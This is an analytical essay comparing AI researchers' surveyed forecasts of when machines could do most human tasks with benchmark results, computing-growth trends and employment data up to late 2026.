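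The twelve-year gap is also less significant than it looks, and the comparison gives no good evidence that the two groups of researchers disagreed about AI. People answer this kind of question in round numbers, and 40 and 50 are adjacent round numbers. The two surveys agree almost exactly on the 90% date. Within the 2016 survey, changing the question format moved the HLMI date by 14 years, and respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 44 years earlier than those who had studied in North America.

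Our World in Data charted the 2018 survey alongside Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey and Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey. It used the 2018 question about 99% of tasks, which the chart's author judged the most comparable with the others. That is a sensible match for Grace's "every task", but beside Zhang's "over 90%" it makes the 2018 respondents look much more cautious than they were, because their date for 90% of tasks was 25 years earlier than their date for 99%.

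### The closest match

Zhang and colleagues' survey is the most similar to the 2018 one. Both surveys covered what machines could do collectively, both used a threshold of about 90% of paid tasks, and they took place little more than a year apart. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors recruited respondents at the July 2018 ICML, where 198 of the 296 researchers in Zhang's analysis had published.

The headline dates are still 17 years apart, with Zhang's at 2060 and the 2018 survey's at 2043. Using only Zhang's fixed-probability answers, which give 2050, narrows the gap to seven years. Aggregation explains little of the remaining gap, since Zhang's 50% date hardly changed between methods and the 2018 aggregate forecast matches the raw median.

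The Prague respondents probably account for about half of the remaining seven years. If their median of 15 years was about half of Stockholm's, as the regression suggests, the Stockholm median was roughly 29 years, or 2047. This crude estimate leaves only about three years to explain, and Zhang's wording was stricter, since machines had to do *more* than 90% of the tasks and do them *better* than the median person paid for the work. But Zhang's respondents could ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for people, which should have made their dates slightly earlier.

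Thresholds seem to matter much more when respondents see several of them. In 2018, respondents who saw both thresholds forecast 99% of tasks 25 years later than 90%. Yet Zhang's respondents, who saw only "over 90%", gave 2060, and Grace's, who saw only "every task", gave 2058 by the same method of analysis. Perhaps people who see a single definition think of "human-level AI" in general and pay little attention to the percentage. The people Zhang re-surveyed in 2019 are a partial counterexample. They still saw the "every task" definition, and their combined forecast was 2076, but they were few and had already given a slightly later date than average in 2016.

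If this is right, the 25-year gap between the 2018 survey's two main results may partly reflect the layout of the questionnaire. The date for 90% displacement has better support because another team got a similar answer when it asked about a single threshold.

### Surveys since then

The date of the 2018 survey does not explain why its results differ from those of the 2016 and 2019 surveys, because opinion hardly changed in those years. The HLMI forecast was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 authors fourteen months later, in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. By then the HLMI forecast had fallen to 2047, and the forecast for full automation of labor had moved from 2164 to 2116.

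Expected timelines had shortened by 2023. In that year's raw fixed-probability results, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, or by 2043. The 2018 respondents had given the same date for only 90% of tasks, at a lower standard and with no limit on cost.

In a third approach, Grace and her colleagues asked respondents how far their own field had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then extrapolated at a constant rate. The median field would reach human level after 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation, which slightly favors the earlier date, although reaching human level in each field doesn't necessarily produce machines that can do everything.

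Adamczewski combines the 2023 answers to both wordings, HLMI and full automation, into one forecast, partly because he found that the HLMI date gets far more publicity. The forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also reports that opinions varied widely, with the middle half of respondents giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

Combining the answers is a reasonable way to acknowledge that the wording matters, though he is only moderately confident that it is an improvement. If question order did push the full automation dates later, the combined forecast is too late. The 2018 survey's answers can't be combined this way because it used only one wording.

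The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence, as defined in the table above. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that they do, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

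People will probably quote 2050 without the condition. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if one interpolates between the published points. The 2050 date is also hard to compare with 2043 or 2068. Leaving out physical work makes the milestone easier to reach, but using a 90th-percentile professional as the standard, rather than a typical human, makes it much harder. Waiting for most of a panel to agree also makes the date later.

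*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a survey by the AI Futures Project, had a median forecast of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Anyone could take part, so the participants were self-selected, and who answered may matter as much here as it did in Prague.

### Asking about employment instead

All these researchers asked what machines could do, but Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked what would happen to work. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts, along with skilled forecasters and members of the public. Respondents first gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy under each scenario.

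In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their cost and reliability. Economists gave this a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the decline, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

Half of that decline is 3.5 percentage points, so economists who assume that machines will outperform people at most tasks by 2030 still expect AI to remove only about 6% of the present labor force by 2050. Participation understates labor displacement because it still counts people who lose their jobs and look for others. Even so, the figure is far below the "90% labor displacement" in the highlights of the 2020 journal article.

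The economists may be too complacent, and only 3% of the invited experts completed Karger and colleagues' survey, which took eight hours on average. But Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the economy was mostly about the effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how soon it would arrive. On employment, then, the 2018 questionnaire covered timing, the smaller source of disagreement.

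## How the forecasts stand against events since 2018

By December 2026, the target date had passed for two of the survey's median forecasts. Respondents expected AI to be capable of 40% of human tasks by 2023, and gave it a 10% chance of reaching 50% by then. Three more forecasts are for 2028. Respondents expected AI to be capable of 60% of human tasks by that year, and gave it an even chance of reaching 50% and a 10% chance of reaching 90%.

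The outcome in 2028 won't show whether the 10% forecast was right or wrong, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. A single outcome can only favor one forecaster over another. If a rival had put the chance at 50%, and AI can do 90% of tasks in 2028, the result would favor the rival five to one. If AI can't, the result would favor the survey's respondents 1.8 to one, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance and the rival gave it 50%. Testing whether people's 10% forecasts come true a tenth of the time takes many separate events, which the survey's five scenarios don't provide because they all depend on how fast AI progresses.

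### The near-term questions

The four calibration questions had much closer dates. Each respondent answered three shared questions and a fourth that varied by conference. In the preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues only paraphrase the questions, so some of the answers are debatable.

| Event | Where asked | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system beats a professional team at the video game Dota 2 | Stockholm | It lost both its matches against professional teams in August 2018, then beat the world champions in April 2019 | No in 2018, yes by 2019 |
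| Deepfakes affect the 2018 US elections | Prague | No known case made a difference | Probably no |
| Level 4 vehicles are available by the end of 2019 | Both | Waymo gave driverless rides to a small group of users near Phoenix, and admitted the general public in October 2020 | Depends on "available" |
| Level 5 vehicles are available by the end of 2021 | Both | Nobody offered one | No |

A level 4 vehicle drives without human help, but only in certain areas or conditions. The Dota 2 result is also less clear than it looks, because earlier in August 2018 OpenAI's system had won a best-of-three match against a team of mostly former professionals. The remaining question was about the quality of milestones from DeepMind, an AI company, and nobody can settle it without the exact wording.

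Outsiders can't score the respondents, because the preprint does not report the probabilities they gave. Anyone with the raw answers could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. On the level 5 question, an answer of 20% would score 0.04 and one of 80% would score 0.64. An answer of 0% would get a perfect score, although the authors treated it as a mistake in their "naive calibration" check. Two of the three shared questions were about self-driving cars, so a respondent's total would depend heavily on their opinion of one industry.

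### Computing power

The clearest miss is the respondents' combined forecast of a more than 75% chance that the computation used to train milestone AI systems would keep doubling every 3.5 months for ten years. At that rate, it would grow nearly elevenfold each year.

Actual growth was much slower. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research institute Epoch AI estimated that it was four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, computation grows between 1,000-fold and 3,100-fold in five years. The survey's chart implied a 145,000-fold increase, which is 50 to 140 times as large. After ten years, the difference would be at least 2,000-fold.

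Cost alone would almost certainly have ended the trend. If a training run cost $1 million in 2018 and computing became a thousand times cheaper over the next decade, a run that kept to the trend would be 21 billion times as large and still cost $21 trillion. Few respondents probably did this calculation.

The overestimate of computing growth has less clear implications for the task forecasts. About half of respondents (51.2%) thought that unlimited computing for all researchers would at least double the rate of AI progress. If they had based their task forecasts on the computing trend, the slower growth should have left AI well behind those forecasts. Yet AI has advanced quickly with far less computation than they expected, so either they underestimated what a given amount could do or they did not connect their answers about computing with their task forecasts.

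### What share of paid tasks AI can do now

Nobody has tested AI on every task people are paid to do. The two best-known benchmarks of paid work compare AI's work with professionals' work, and their results differ widely.

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to American GDP. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe most of the tasks as research and writing, and professionals need about seven hours for each. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. GPT-5.5 has the highest official score in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, winning or tying 84.9% of comparisons. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes article from October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* includes newer models, and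 Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, but these ratings only compare models with each other.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects from the freelance platform Upwork, such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours of human work and a mean of 28.9 (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By October 2026, Opus 5.5 led Scale Labs' leaderboard with 21.25%, or 51 projects, one more than GPT-6 Astra.

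GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on one test and 6.3% on the other. The length of the projects doesn't explain the gap, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as human completion time rises. The kind of work matters more. Current models can finish in minutes coding that takes a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

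A score of 100% is also too high a bar for matching the survey's "typical human". If experts declare a tie in 14% of GDPval comparisons, as they did for an earlier GPT model, two equally good professionals would each win or tie 57% of the time. GPT-5.5 scores well above that. A second freelancer would presumably fail some of the Remote Labor Index projects too, so AI's score of 21% somewhat understates how close it is to human performance.

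#### Physical work, reliability and weighting

Both benchmarks leave out physical labor, and the Remote Labor Index also excludes work involving direct contact with clients. The next table converts the two top scores into a share of all human tasks, assuming for simplicity that AI can do no physical work. Its first row uses the short list of computer tasks from *Future of Work with AI Agents*, which is 11.3% of O\*NET. The other two rows are illustrative.

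| Computer tasks as a share of all tasks | AI's share of all tasks at 84.9% success | At 21.25% success |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 10% | 2% |
| One third | 28% | 7% |
| One half | 42% | 11% |

These figures range from 2% to 42%, even though they involve no disagreement about how the models performed on the tests. Counting some physical tasks would raise them all a little, since driverless taxis already carry paying passengers.

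Reliability could change the answer just as much. An 85% success rate might mean that AI always succeeds at 85% of the kinds of task and always fails at the rest, or that it succeeds 85% of the time at every kind. If an employer requires 95% reliability, AI can do 85% of the tasks in the first case and none in the second.

Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work show that AI models can score well on average and still fall far short of a usable employee. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 of the tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best models earned an average of 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) describes a later round with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

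Even on a single benchmark, an agent's score can depend on whether projects are counted equally or weighted by value. Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, so the cheaper 120 are worth at most $24,000 of the $143,991 total. An agent that completed only those 120 would score 50% by number and at most 17% by value.

#### Exposure and observed use

Other researchers rate tasks from their descriptions without testing any models on them. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. They estimated that 15% of American workers' tasks were exposed to language models alone, and between 47% and 56% when they included software built on the models, much of which did not exist yet. Exposure is also a lower standard than the survey's, because a person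 may still have to do the other half of the work.

Data on actual use have the opposite weakness, since people don't use AI for everything it can do. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa and colleagues at Anthropic matched millions of conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, and for at least three quarters in about 4%. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues built a similar index from public chat data in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), so outsiders no longer depend on a company's private records.

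Taken literally, the 40% forecast for 2023 was probably too high. In the original GDPval results, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, matched or beat human experts on only about 12% of tasks, all of them digital. Those experts set a higher standard than a typical human, but AI in 2023 could also do very little physical work. However, in 2018, when no system could reliably write a business letter, the median respondent estimated that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks. If tasks are counted that generously, 40% in 2023 looks about right.

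For 2028, much depends on robots. If half of all tasks are physical, an AI that could do every computer task would still have to do a fifth of the physical ones to reach 60% of all tasks, and four fifths of them to reach 90%. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges the newest models to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that this standard excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs.

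### Employment

So far, AI has changed what software can do much more than it has changed total employment. The strongest evidence of an effect on employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Metaculus, in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* of forecasts about American work, contrasts this finding with research from Yale's Budget Lab that has found no strong evidence of an effect yet.

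Both findings can be right. If those young workers made up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about a quarter of one percent, which is easy to miss in national statistics.

Employers attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, fewer than one for every thousand workers, according to data from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The count misses jobs that employers leave unfilled, but it may also include cuts they would have made anyway.

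The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other office, sales or customer service jobs, usually for less pay.

The fall has been steeper in freelance work, where a client can just stop posting projects. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. In 2025, writing projects fell by 32% and translation projects by 20%. Upwork's managers said AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. AI can't account for all of this, since demand for expert work may have weakened for other reasons.

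Small contracts like these make up much of the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent still fails almost four times in five. A client who would reject the AI's work from a paid freelancer may accept it at almost no cost, so people can lose paid work before AI matches them at it. The losses are uneven, though. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for projects related to AI.

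Slow adoption can also delay displacement. According to Metaculus, only 15% of American workers used AI daily in May 2026. One of its forecasters cites the example of workers who processed photographic film. Digital cameras had made their trade more or less obsolete, but their numbers still took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015.

Metaculus's median forecasts put American employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. Official projections, which Metaculus treats as a baseline with little or no AI, show employment growing by about 3% over a decade. The 2035 forecast is therefore about seven percentage points below the baseline, though AI may not account for the whole gap. The forecasters also expect unemployment among new graduates to nearly double by 2035.

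The forecasts sometimes differ from the exposure ratings. Forecasters expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs, despite their high exposure, because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. They expect robots to replace more warehouse workers by 2035, even though those workers rank low on exposure.

### Newer forecasts

Other forecasters' records suggest that the 2018 survey's dates may be too late. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

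Todd's evidence covers measures such as benchmark scores and company revenue over short periods, so it is only indirectly relevant to tasks like nursing or plumbing. It does show that experts who follow AI closely can be too cautious even when forecasting only a year or so ahead. The 2018 respondents, however, were not cautious enough about computing.

The AI Futures Project forecasts much faster progress in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In 2018, the median survey respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would reach a much easier milestone by about the same date: doing 90% of tasks as well as a typical human. The group's main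 evidence is its estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is a narrow basis for a forecast about nearly all work.

Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a conditional median of 2050 in spring 2026. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040, which is later than the AI Futures Project expects but three years before the 2018 median for 90% of human tasks and 28 years before the median for 99%.
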